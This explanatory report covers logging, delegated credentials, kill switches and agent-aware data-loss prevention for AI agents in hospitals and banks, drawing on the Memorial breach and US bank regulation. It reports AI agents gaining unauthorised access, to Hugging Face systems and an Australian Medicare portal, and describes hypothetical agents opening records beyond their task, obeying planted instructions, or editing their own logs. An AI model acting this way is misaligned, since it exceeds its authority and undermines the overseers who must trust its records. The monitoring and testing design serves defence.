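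On 12 April 2012 Memorial reported a breach by two of its own employees to HHS, according to Faegre Drinker's *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff* (2017). Its investigation then found 12 users at affiliated practices, whose access potentially affected another 105,646 people, or about nine in ten of the total. Memorial added to its first report three months later, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *OCR Settlement Emphasizes Importance of Audit Controls*. Some of the improper access led to federal charges over the sale of patient data and fraudulent tax returns.

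HHS found that Memorial had policies on staff access but no procedures for reviewing, changing or ending it. Memorial also didn't regularly review its records of activity, although its own risk analyses between 2007 and 2012 had identified this risk several times. Memorial disagreed with many of the allegations and admitted no liability, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Memorial Healthcare Systems Agrees to $5.5 Million HIPAA Settlement*. It still agreed to a three-year plan of corrections.

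### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA rules require a hospital to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data and to give each user a unique name or number. The hospital must also regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports, though the rules do not say how often. Memorial presumably had usable logs, since its investigators could later work out what had happened over a year.

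Another duty, the minimum necessary standard, limits the use and disclosure of patient data to what the purpose requires. The hospital has to decide which groups of staff need which kinds of data and restrict their access accordingly. The standard doesn't apply to disclosures to a clinician for treatment. An agent that helps a cardiologist treat patients may therefore have good reason to read whole charts, whereas an agent that prepares bills needs dates and procedure codes but not psychiatric notes. The hospital has to enforce this difference in the tool that fetches the data, because if the billing agent's search tool returns whole charts, the model receives them even if it has been instructed not to use them.

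### Why the login worked and what the log could show

Access control checks a login against a list of accounts and permissions. At Memorial, the account existed and had permission to open the records, so the login passed. The check could not show who was typing or whether that person was treating the patient.

The log was more informative because it covered many days. Comparing active accounts with a list of current staff would have exposed the login the first time someone used it after the employee left. This check takes little effort and produces few false alarms, but the hospital needs up-to-date staff lists from the affiliated practices as well as its own.

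The volume of access may also have been unusual. Over the year, 80,000 people averages about 220 a day, probably far more than one employee of a doctors' practice would need to look up. The daily figures could have varied widely, and a single search screen can display dozens of names. Even so, anyone who compared the account with others at the same practice would have had reason to ask questions.

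### An agent under a clinician's login

Suppose a cardiologist has an agent that prepares summaries for the next day's clinic. On Monday night the agent signs in with her login and opens the charts of the 14 patients she will see on Tuesday. On Thursday night the same account opens 400 charts, mostly of people she has never treated.

The account holder may have told the agent to find candidates for a research study. A colleague who knows her password may have been copying records. Or the agent may have searched the whole hospital's records for similar patients to improve one summary. If the log contains only the account, the chart and the time, an investigator cannot distinguish these cases and may not realise that an agent was involved.

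To separate them, the log needs more fields for every chart an agent opens.

| Field | Monday's entry | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Clinic-summary agent, version 3 | Software opened the chart, and which software |
| Person represented | The cardiologist's staff number | Whose work the agent was doing |
| Task | Summaries for Tuesday's 14 patients | Whether the chart was part of the job |
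| Approval | The cardiologist, Monday, 5:40 p.m. | Who allowed the task, and how much they allowed |
| Session number | 20817 | Where to find the full session trace |

The harness or the login service should fill in the log's task field from the clinic's appointment system and its approval field from the button the cardiologist pressed. If the model filled in these fields itself, an agent that had opened 400 charts outside its task could describe the task as a review of 400 patients, and the log would look consistent.

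The agent also needs its own credential, separate from the cardiologist's. Under delegation, it signs in as itself and presents a short-lived pass that names her and the task. The records system can then allow only what all of them permit:

allowed records = A ∩ U ∩ T

Here A is the set of records the agent may open, U is the set the cardiologist may open, and T is the set the task requires. If the agent may open any cardiology chart, the cardiologist may open 30,000 charts, and the task names 14 cardiology patients, the agent can open only those 14 patients' charts. If the agent gives part of the work to a second agent, it must also give that agent the pass.

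Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise, draw a related distinction between an agent's access to a system and its actual authority. The cardiologist's login opens 30,000 charts, but she gave the agent authority over 14. Hospitals have long relied on training and discipline to stop staff with wider access from exceeding their authority. An agent has no career to lose, so the hospital has more reason to match the agent's access to its authority.

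### Comparisons that reveal misuse

A hospital may need years to adopt full delegation, because its records system has to support it. Until then, reviewers can compare the log with other records the hospital keeps.

| Comparison | Misuse it can reveal | Harmless activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Charts opened per hour with the usual rate | Bulk copying | A clinical audit |
| Charts opened with appointments, admissions and referrals | Access to patients outside the clinician's care | Emergency cover, a second opinion |
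| Charts opened with the agent's task | An agent that goes beyond its job | A mother's chart, opened for her newborn's care |
| Logins with the staff list and rota | Use of an absent or former employee's account | Work from home after a shift |

It is easier to compare the records opened with the task at hand for agents than for people. A doctor seldom writes down a reason before opening a chart, so a reviewer has to infer one from appointments and referrals. An agent's harness can store the task every time. If the task on Thursday night named a few patients, a reviewer would notice the 400 opened charts without any statistics.

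Comparing an account's activity with its usual rate requires a baseline, a measure of what is normal for that account. If an agent and a clinician share a login, the baseline can become useless. Suppose a cardiologist opens an average of 10 charts an hour, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3. If the hospital raises an alert at three standard deviations above the average, the threshold is 10 + 3 × 3 = 19 charts an hour.

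Now the cardiologist adds an agent that checks charts for overdue blood tests, and in one hour out of ten the account opens about 150 charts. The average rises to 24 and the standard deviation to about 42, so the threshold becomes 24 + 3 × 42 = 150. A colleague who used her password to copy 100 charts in an hour would no longer trigger an alert, as they would have under the old limit of 19. If the agent had its own credentials, the hospital could keep that limit for the cardiologist and set another for the agent.

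A baseline also fails if it already includes the misuse. At Memorial the login was in use every day, so software that learned the account's usual activity during those months would have treated the breach as normal. The hospital can avoid this problem by comparing the account's activity with that of similar accounts or with the patients the practice was treating. Neither comparison would detect an agent that opens only the right charts but sends their contents to the wrong place. To detect that, the hospital has to track the data after the agent reads it.

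### What US banks are reported to be doing

Several large and mid-sized US banks have begun to treat their AI agents more like employees, giving them defined credentials, permissions and limits, according to a Reuters account from November 2026. The banks were reacting to a July incident in which OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, and other organisations. Several banks set up internal teams to look for similar weaknesses. Reuters reported that no bank had so far been affected by such an incident. The account appeared in Hindustan Times and, credited to Reuters, in The News International as *US banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*.

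The evidence is thin because the account relies on unnamed banking and industry sources and does not link any of the measures for internal agents to a particular bank. The table shows how many sources there are for each measure, but the same person may be counted in several rows.

| Measure | Reported status | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what agents can reach, and improve detection of harmful activity | Under way | 4 |
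| Restrict agents' credentials and activities, and isolate test systems | Under way | 2 |
| Bring agents into existing identity and access programmes | Under way | 2 |
| Keep passwords, activity records and security controls away from agents | Some controls already existed; banks have tested or extended them | 3 |
| Limit how long agents run | Under way | 1 |
| Record the systems an agent used, its actions and any approval | Described as necessary | 1 |
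| Detect agents that use staff credentials | Under study | 4 |
| Disconnect faulty or compromised agents with "kill switches" | Under review | 4 |
| Prepare backup processes for work that agents do | In testing | 1 |

Some banks' "digital employees" had company logins before the July incident, according to a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. At BNY, one agent looked for weaknesses in the bank's systems, wrote code to fix them and submitted it to a human manager for approval. BNY also barred its agents from broad access to company information.

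A time limit on each agent session restricts the damage from an unnoticed fault. If an agent can open at most five customer records a minute and must stop after 20 minutes, one session can expose no more than 100 records. The bank also needs a cap on the total across all sessions, similar to a daily limit on payments.

An agent with an employee's file permissions may be able to edit or delete the logs of its own work. To prevent this, the bank can send each log entry to a storage system where the agent has no account. Tamper-evident logging can also reveal later changes.

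#### Finding an agent behind a staff login

Banks have apparently not settled on how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, since the four sources say the banks are studying this. An employee may give an agent a password to save time, or the agent may find one in a file it can read. The login then succeeds, as it did at Memorial.

An agent using staff credentials is easiest to detect if the bank runs its agents on dedicated machines. Staff should never sign in from those machines, so any staff credential that appears there should trigger an alert. If the agent runs on an employee's own laptop, the bank has to rely on weaker signs, such as requests at perfectly regular intervals, activity that continues for hours after the employee has left the building, or the same account in use in two places. The bank can also compare staff logins with the harness's session records. If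 a customer record is opened under an employee's name at the moment the harness logs a tool call for it, the agent probably opened it.

Banks face the same difficulty with their customers' agents. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* summarises a report by the news site Axios that some customers had given outside agents their login details and that banks struggled to tell whether an agent was following the customer's instructions. Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, though people familiar with its decision said it had begun blocking outside agents.

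Charles Schwab, a large US broker, also blocks such agents but plans to offer them an approved route. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describes a connection through MCP that would let outside agents look up balances and do research but not move money. Schwab would enforce these limits through permissions. The same approach could work inside a firm, because staff have less reason to share passwords with an agent that already has a suitable connection for the task.

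#### Shutting an agent down

According to the Reuters account, banks want a kill switch to disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it created, since a script the agent started might keep running after the model stops.

An agent is harder to stop when it shares a staff member's credentials. If the cardiologist's agent misbehaves during her clinic while using her login, disabling the login stops the agent but also locks her out of her patients' charts. If the agent has its own credential, the hospital can disable that without affecting her access. Shutting the agent down does not undo what it has already done, just as a broker cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades.

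The bank also needs another way to do the agent's work. The reported backup tests cover loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. If the bank disconnects an agent at 2 a.m. while it is sorting fraud alerts, fraudulent payments may go through unless staff or older software take over. A bank without a tested backup may hesitate to disconnect an agent when it should.

### When the firm learns too late

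Shutting down an agent helps only if someone knows it has done something wrong. In 2026 it took the Australian government nearly three months to learn that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to files on a public website with statistics about Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme.

- **18 June:** the agent gained access, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.
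- **Mid-August:** OpenAI found the activity during a review of earlier training and evaluation, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays from the company's own account.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff read the message the next day.
- **15 September:** Services Australia reported the incident to the national cyber-security centre.

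OpenAI did not learn of the access for about eight weeks, then took nearly four more to tell anyone in the government. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government ordered a review of why its own systems had failed to detect the access.

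In Australia, notice came 84 days after the access. A regulated firm could face a similar delay if a supplier runs its agents. The firm can require prompt notice in the contract, name a contact who will read the notice, and keep its own logs for longer than a late warning might take to arrive.

### What US bank regulators say about agents

*Model Risk Management* (2026), the main US guidance on banks' models, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing guidance from 2011.

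The guidance would fit agents poorly in any case. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bank can test such an estimate by checking whether borrowers later default. But an agent takes actions like opening records and sending messages, and testing its predictions would not show whether it had stayed within its authority.

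Banks still need to control their agents. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote in the guidance saying that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for systems outside its scope. The guidance is not enforceable, and KPMG (2026) explains that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may if insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

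Reuters reported in October, again citing unnamed sources, that the three agencies also wanted to know how banks limit, monitor, audit and shut down their agents (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, which does cover agents. It uses the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework does show what examiners may look at, including whether a bank's records are good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions and whether the bank can see what a supplier's agents are doing.

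The framework ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of a failure. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest covers human-controlled uses that expose no customer or financial data. The highest covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. An agent that can read customer records and send payments would probably belong near the top, even if its software is simple.

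The framework also supports comparing an agent's actions with its task. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a bank may document an agent's purpose in testable terms and keep an inventory that links each use to an owner and a set of permissions. Activity outside that purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, if a bank's agent opened 400 customer files to write one letter, the letter's accuracy would not justify opening so many files.

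National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that a human reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an action, and that just clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. A log of approval times can expose the most cursory approvals, such as a manager approving 200 of an agent's requests in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each.

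## Agent-aware data-loss prevention: from a recorded action to a reviewed alert

A firm that records which files its agents open and where they send data still has to find the few records that matter, ideally before the data leaves the firm. Agent-aware data-loss prevention (DLP) software examines an agent's tool calls and their results together with the task the agent is performing, whereas conventional DLP mostly examines one file or message at a time. Several vendors now sell agent-aware products, but surveys suggest that many firms still struggle with conventional DLP.

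### What firms can see today

Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports on a survey of 433 IT and security professionals, published in October. Among respondents who had experienced data loss, only 16 per cent said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew describes the 16 per cent as a share of all detections, which would be a much broader finding. The figure doesn't mean that DLP misses 84 per cent of leaks, because an incident that DLP stops in time is less likely to be a respondent's most significant one.

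Respondents named generative AI tools more often than any other route as a data-loss risk, yet only 29 per cent could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to them. Even that report would not cover the brokerage's client review, because it left through the mail system. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, sells an AI-based DLP product and calls rule-based DLP broken in its advertising, so the results suit its marketing.

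According to the business site Under30CEO, a New Relic survey found that 22 per cent of finance firms run AI agents with no monitoring. Of the 278 finance respondents, 38 per cent monitored agentic systems, compared with 44 per cent of the full sample of 2,575. New Relic sells observability software, which tracks whether programs run correctly and how quickly they recover from faults. This kind of monitoring could miss a data leak, because an agent can send a client's data to the wrong address without any software fault.

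Small changes in these figures mean little. New Relic's *$1.8 Million Per Hour*, which announced the previous year's results, reported that 50 per cent of 156 respondents in finance used AI monitoring. The 2026 figure for AI applications is 42 per cent. Firms probably haven't removed that much monitoring in a year, so the drop more likely reflects a change in the question or the sample.

In June 2026 a Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 62 per cent of financial organisations had deployed agents. Twenty per cent of respondents reported AI security incidents and another 21 per cent were unsure whether they had had any, so the true share could be about twice the reported one. Anjuna, which sells software that protects programs while they run, commissioned the survey.

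Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double* reports alert counts from the security vendor Netskope's own products. Of every 10,000 alerts about AI use, 8,752 concerned sensitive data that a user or agent sent to an AI application. Another 924 concerned data that an AI service returned to a user or agent with no right to it. Alerts of this second type rose in a year from an average of 12 to 31 per organisation each week, which Netskope attributes to the spread of MCP.

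Heavier use of AI may explain much of the rise. The average number of prompts per organisation grew from 1,498 to 4,731 a week over the same year, so the rate of these alerts fell from about 8 to 6.6 per 1,000 prompts. The figures count what Netskope's software flagged, which may differ from what leaked. Neither category describes an agent that reads a client's record legitimately and then emails it to an outsider.

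### A commercial design and an alternative

Bedrock Data, a data-security company, announced in November 2026 that its Agent DLP product infers the business purpose of a user's request and compares the agent's actions with that purpose. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* reports the company's claims but gives no detection or false-positive rates.

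In Claude Code and Codex, agent DLP runs as a hook, a check that the harness calls at a set moment. It can also run at a gateway or inside the environments where firms host their own agents, such as Amazon's AgentCore. The firm writes its policies in ordinary language. The product checks each action against the policy, the inferred purpose and the actions before it, then reviews the session as a whole.

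When an action puts sensitive data at risk, the policy determines whether the product alerts the security team, masks the data or blocks the action. For example, the product can mask one item when a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis would otherwise appear together, even if the agent collected them in separate steps. In one of Bedrock Data's launch examples, the product blocks a customer-support agent's query because it returned an address, a card number and a social security number. In another, it logs a marketing agent's query for customers' email addresses without blocking it.

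The strict rule in the support example protects the customer, but its block might also prevent the agent from answering a question about a delivery. Masking the two numbers instead would leave the address visible to the agent.

At the brokerage, a request to "prepare the client review" accounts for the database query and the file, but not for an email to a private address, so comparing the agent's actions with the purpose of the request could flag the email. If the assistant had instead typed "prepare the client review and email it to her at home", the email would fit the purpose, and only the client's record could show that the address was wrong. A dishonest employee can also type a plausible purpose. The method should therefore work best when the user's request is honest and the agent departs from it, either because it follows a planted instruction or because it overreaches.

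Anthropic's inference hooks give DLP products another place to connect. According to Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026), a firm's DLP server can inspect prompts and tool-call results before they reach Claude. In the client review, the server would see the client's record on its way to the model, but would have to allow it through because the review needs it. Teleskope, another vendor, points out that these hooks inspect what goes into the model but not what comes out. The request to send the email goes from the model to the harness, so the hooks would not inspect it.

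Products that use the hooks can add information about the user. Cyera's *Detect and Block Sensitive Prompts Through Claude's Inference Hooks* describes a check that lets a member of the legal team retrieve case files containing personal data but gives a different verdict for someone outside the team. This would stop an employee from using an agent to browse files unrelated to their work, but it wouldn't stop the client review, because the assistant is entitled to the client's record.

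Gartner analyst Andrew Bales recommends adding controls closer to the data. In an interview with IT Brew, he suggested restricting people and AI to specific environments, which may require carefully configuring a source such as SharePoint. He also recommended encryption, and monitoring in browsers and on laptops to identify sensitive data going into AI systems.

Restricting the data an agent can read limits a leak even if nobody recognises it. If the brokerage's database gives the agent only the record of the client named in the task, as a hospital could do with patients' charts, the agent can leak at most one client's record per session. But it can still send that record to the wrong address, so the brokerage also needs to monitor the agent's actions.

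### Recording and classifying each action

Monitoring starts with the harness, which should write an event for every tool call. The event needs enough detail for software to judge the call later without guessing. For the email in the client review, it might look like this:

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Session and event number | Session 3318, event 5 | Connects the email to earlier steps |
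| Agent and user | Review agent, working for the assistant | Finds the right permissions and the person to ask |
| Task | Review for client 20417 | Shows which client's data belongs in the session |
| Action and destination | Send email to an outside address | Allows a comparison with the client's record |
| Data found | Account numbers, holdings | Shows whether the content is sensitive |
| Data's origin | Client database, event 2 | Identifies the content even after rewording |
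| Decision | Allowed, no approval | Shows which control acted, and how |

DLP software fills in the "data found" field by scanning the attachment for account numbers and other known patterns. The scan can miss sensitive data that an agent has changed, and agents routinely change data in ways that remove these patterns. An agent may summarise a portfolio as "mostly utilities, worth about two million", translate it, or compress the file. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 Unified Data Security Report* (2026), only 9 per cent of organisations could reliably recognise sensitive data after it had been modified. Netskope, which distributes the report, sells software for this problem.

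When the agent reads a confidential record, the software attaches the record's label to the session, and then to every file or message the agent creates afterwards. The "origin" field therefore doesn't depend on wording, and the summary of the portfolio would inherit the label even though it contains no account number.

Inherited labels can spread too far. If an agent reads one confidential record and then books a meeting room, the booking would carry a confidential label. The firm can mark a message as "contains client data" when the scan finds a match and as "written after reading client data" when only the inherited label applies. It might then hold an outside email with the first mark, and could send one with only the second to a further check that reads the text.

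The volume of data returned is also useful and easy to record. As a tool call, a query that returned one row can look almost identical to one that returned 4,000. If the event includes the row count, a simple rule can distinguish them.

### Joining actions into a session

To judge a task as a whole, the software has to find all the events that belong to it. The harness can give them a shared session number, but it must also pass that number to any second agent or script it starts. Otherwise, a second agent's email would look like a separate task, with no sign that the first agent had read the client database.

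Other systems' records usually lack the session number, so the firm has to match them to the session by other details. Matching by time alone can lead to errors. If the mail server's clock is two minutes slow, the email may appear to leave before the agent wrote the attachment. Event numbers from the harness avoid this problem for the steps it controls.

The firm also has to decide when a session ends. Some agents run for days and do many unrelated jobs, so ending the session at midnight could separate a database query from the email that used its results. Ending it after each task would keep them together. To catch leaks that an employee spreads over many sessions, the software can keep running totals for each user and outside recipient, such as the number of different clients whose data the recipient has received in 90 days. The firm can keep these totals after it deletes the full traces.

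### Rules first, then a model

Fixed rules should check each event first because they are fast and always give the same result for the same event. At the brokerage, one rule could hold any email that sends client data to an outside address not listed in that client's record. The rule would catch the client review without any judgment about purpose.

A language model can then read the whole session for problems that the firm's rules don't cover. It needs the user's request, any standing instructions, the tool calls in order, the destinations and the firm's policy. The firm can ask the model for a verdict and the numbers of the events that support it. A reviewer can check a statement such as "event 5 sends the result of event 2 to an unknown address" in a minute or two, but can't check a risk score of 0.8 without knowing which events led to it.

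The reviewing model is vulnerable to some of the same attacks as the agent. If an outsider planted an instruction in a client's notes, the session trace contains that text, which may include a claim, aimed at any reviewer, that the transfer is approved. The firm can reduce this risk by accepting approvals only from the harness's approval field. It can also give the model just a description of each tool result at first, such as "client notes, 300 words", and provide the full text only if the first review is inconclusive.

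The cost depends heavily on how often the model reads the session. Suppose a firm's agents run 2,000 sessions a day, each with 50 actions, and each action adds 500 tokens (the pieces of text that models process and suppliers charge for).

- One reading at the end of each session takes 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens, or 50 million a day for all sessions.
- A fresh reading of the history at every action takes (1 + 2 + … + 50) × 500 = 637,500 tokens per session, or about 1.3 billion a day.

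At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the first method costs $50 a day and the second about $1,275. Suppliers may charge less for text that a model has read before, which would narrow the gap. However, the cheaper method gives its verdict only after the agent has finished. A firm could instead have the model read the session only when the agent tries to send something outside the firm.

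### How many alerts are real

A monitor can have good error rates and still produce mostly false alarms, because leaks are rare. The share of alerts that are real depends on three quantities:

share real = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate (the share of leaks that the monitor flags), f is the false-positive rate, and b is the base rate (the share of all checked items that are leaks).

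Suppose that 20 of the same firm's 100,000 daily actions are leaks. The monitor evaluates each action separately, detects 90 per cent of leaks and flags 1 per cent of harmless actions. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 leaks and about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless actions. Of the roughly 1,018 alerts, 18 are real leaks, or 1.8 per cent.

Now suppose that the 20 leaks are in 20 different sessions, and that the monitor gives one verdict on each of the 2,000 sessions, with the same error rates. It flags 18 of the leaking sessions and about 20 of the 1,980 clean ones, so about 48 per cent of its alerts are real. The monitor is no more accurate than before, but the share is higher because one session in 100 contains a leak, compared with one action in 5,000.

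A firm does not get this benefit just by grouping its existing alerts by session. Suppose the software still checks each action separately and flags a session if any action triggers an alert. If the errors are independent, a clean session of 50 actions has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, chance of passing. The software therefore flags about 39 per cent of clean sessions, or about 780 a day.

| Method | Alerts a day | Leaks or leaking sessions flagged | Share real |
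|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each action, 1% false positives | 1,018 | 18 | 1.8% |
| Flag a session if any action triggers an alert | 801 | 19 | 2.3% |
| Judge each session once, 1% false positives | 38 | 18 | 48% |
| Judge each session once, 5% false positives | 117 | 18 | 15% |

Errors often cluster. If one harmless kind of report triggers ten alerts whenever an agent prepares it, the 1,000 false alerts might affect only 100 sessions. Grouping the alerts would then help considerably, and correcting one rule might remove most of them. Without clustering, a monitor that adds up separate alerts would need a false-positive rate of about 0.02 per cent per action to flag only 1 per cent of clean sessions.

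A 1 per cent false-positive rate may also be hard to achieve when the monitor judges each session once. A session contains 50 times as much material as an action, so the monitor has more chances to find something that looks suspicious. The Kekatos rules flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless office runs, and C-Trace's error rates rose when its data labels were wrong. The table's last row therefore matters for planning, because if the false-positive rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the number of alerts triples and the monitor finds no more leaks.

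The firm also does not know how many leaks there are. If there were two a day instead of 20, session review at a 1 per cent false-positive rate would still produce about 20 false alerts a day, and only 8 per cent of alerts would be real. A reviewer might then go a day without seeing a leak and start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

The methods require different amounts of staff time. If each action alert takes ten minutes to review, 1,018 alerts take about 170 hours, or one day's work for 24 people reviewing for seven hours each. A session takes longer to read, but at 20 minutes each, 38 sessions take just under 13 hours, which two people could manage in a day.

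### Blocking, holding and alerting

An alert takes a reviewer's time, and a block also interrupts the work. If the firm blocked every action that the first monitor flagged, about 39 per cent of harmless sessions would be blocked at least once, and staff would soon ask for exceptions. The Cloud Security Alliance says that false positives and business pressure limit DLP enforcement.

The firm can reserve its strictest check for actions that send data outside. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 daily actions do this, and they include all 20 leaks. At 90 per cent detection and 1 per cent false positives, the monitor would stop 18 leaks and about 10 harmless messages. This produces fewer alerts than session review, and they come before the data leaves. The false-positive rate would probably be higher than 1 per cent, because a proper email to a client resembles an improper one more closely than a file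 search does. At 5 per cent, the monitor would stop 49 harmless messages along with the 18 leaks.

This approach works only if the firm knows every route by which data can leave. The guardscope experiment found agent actions that no control checked, so the firm should block unknown network destinations by default and keep reviewing whole sessions afterwards.

The right response also depends on whether someone can undo the action.

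| Situation | Response | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Client data is about to go to an unknown outside address | Hold the message for a person | The client waits |
| A tool returns a social security number that the task does not need | Mask the number | The agent may lack a detail it needed after all |
| The agent copies a file to an unusual internal folder | Let it continue and send an alert | A reviewer spends some time |
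| The agent tries to upload a file to a prohibited site | Block the upload | Someone has to request an exception |

A hold suits email because a short delay rarely does much harm. If nobody reviews the message in time, the safe default is to leave it unsent and tell the assistant. The harness should also tell the agent that the message is waiting for a decision, because an agent that receives only an error may try another way to send the file.

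A new rule can first run in observe mode, where the software records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Bruno Kurtic, Bedrock Data's chief executive, told Help Net Security that the riskiest activity in early deployments often matched no existing policy. He has a product to sell, but his remark is a good reason to watch agents before writing many rules. After a few weeks, the firm can calculate how often each rule would have stopped harmless work and turn on blocking for the accurate ones. The firm should block severe and obvious cases, such as an upload of the whole client database, from the first day.

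### The reviewer's decision

Someone reviewing a held email needs to see the request, the recipient, the sensitive passages and the steps that produced them on one screen. For the client review, the screen would also show that the address is missing from the client's record, so the reviewer could ask the assistant whether they recognise it. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence, since a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact.

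The reviewer needs more options than "real" and "false" for recording the decision. If the client has changed her email address, the email was proper and someone should update her record. If the agent found the address in an old thread, the agent or its tools need correcting. If a document contained a planted instruction, the security team should search other sessions for the same text. If the assistant arranged the transfer, the case goes to the staff who investigate misconduct, and the reviewer should not question the assistant alone.

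If the data has already left the firm, the reviewer should be able to disable the agent's credential and ask the recipient to delete the message without waiting for anyone to establish the cause. Meanwhile, legal or privacy staff can decide whether the firm has to notify the client.

Supervisors should occasionally check alerts that reviewers dismissed, because a tired reviewer can dismiss a correct alert and miss a leak. Randomly checking sessions that the monitor did not flag is less productive. In the example above, session review flags 38 sessions and leaves 1,962 unflagged, two of which contain leaks. A supervisor who reads 50 unflagged sessions a day will find a missed leak about once every 20 working days. At 20 minutes per session, this reading takes more than 16 hours a day, longer than reviewing the alerts.

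### What to keep after the decision

Agent records need little storage. If each of the 100,000 daily actions takes up five kilobytes, a year of 250 working days produces about 125 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The bigger drawback of keeping the records is the risk of holding a second copy of so much client data.

The firm can therefore keep different records for different periods. When an alert leads to an investigation, the firm should exempt the full session trace from automatic deletion until the case closes. For a session without an alert, it can delete the text sooner and keep the metadata, such as the user, tools, recipients and data types, unless a record-keeping rule requires the full text. It should also record which version of the rule or model produced the verdict. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the monitor missed a leak or the firm had not yet written the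 relevant rule.

Late warnings are a reason not to delete trace text too soon. If a firm deleted the text of unflagged traces after 30 days, it would have only metadata to check a warning that came as late as the one in the Australian Medicare case.

### Testing with planted leaks

A firm can measure its detection rate by planting leaks of its own. It can't calculate the rate from its alerts alone, because they don't include the leaks it missed. The brokerage could create fictional clients, put their records in the database and have an agent email them to an outside mailbox that the firm controls. This tests the monitor on a realistic leak without any risk to a real client.

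The test should include different kinds of leak:

- a file with the client's account number in plain form
- a summary that contains no account number
- a compressed or translated file
- a planted instruction in a client's notes
- one client's data a day to the same address, over two weeks
- an upload by a script that makes no tool call.

The firm should report results separately for each kind of test case. A monitor that caught every plain account number and no summaries could score 90 per cent overall if nine in ten test cases used plain account numbers.

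A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of leaks a monitor catches. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 planted leaks, the measured rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate for leaks of that kind could plausibly be between 78 and 97 per cent. The firm also needs harmless sessions to measure the false-positive rate. If the monitor flags none of 300 harmless sessions, the firm can be about 95 per cent confident that this rate is below 1 per cent, provided the sessions resemble ordinary work.

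The test's result depends on response time as well as detection. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, proposes metrics that a firm can calculate from agents' traces, including an "unsafe action rate" and a "time to contain". The brokerage could record how long each planted leak took to reach a reviewer and how long the reviewer then took to stop the agent. Faster software will not help if the monitor flags an email in two seconds but nobody reads the alert until Monday morning.

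Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they may review them more carefully than usual. A test coordinator has to know, so that the firm doesn't notify a fictional client or discipline an employee over a test. The firm should repeat the test after it changes a rule or a supplier updates the model, the harness or the DLP product, because correct settings can still fail, as they did in Copilot.
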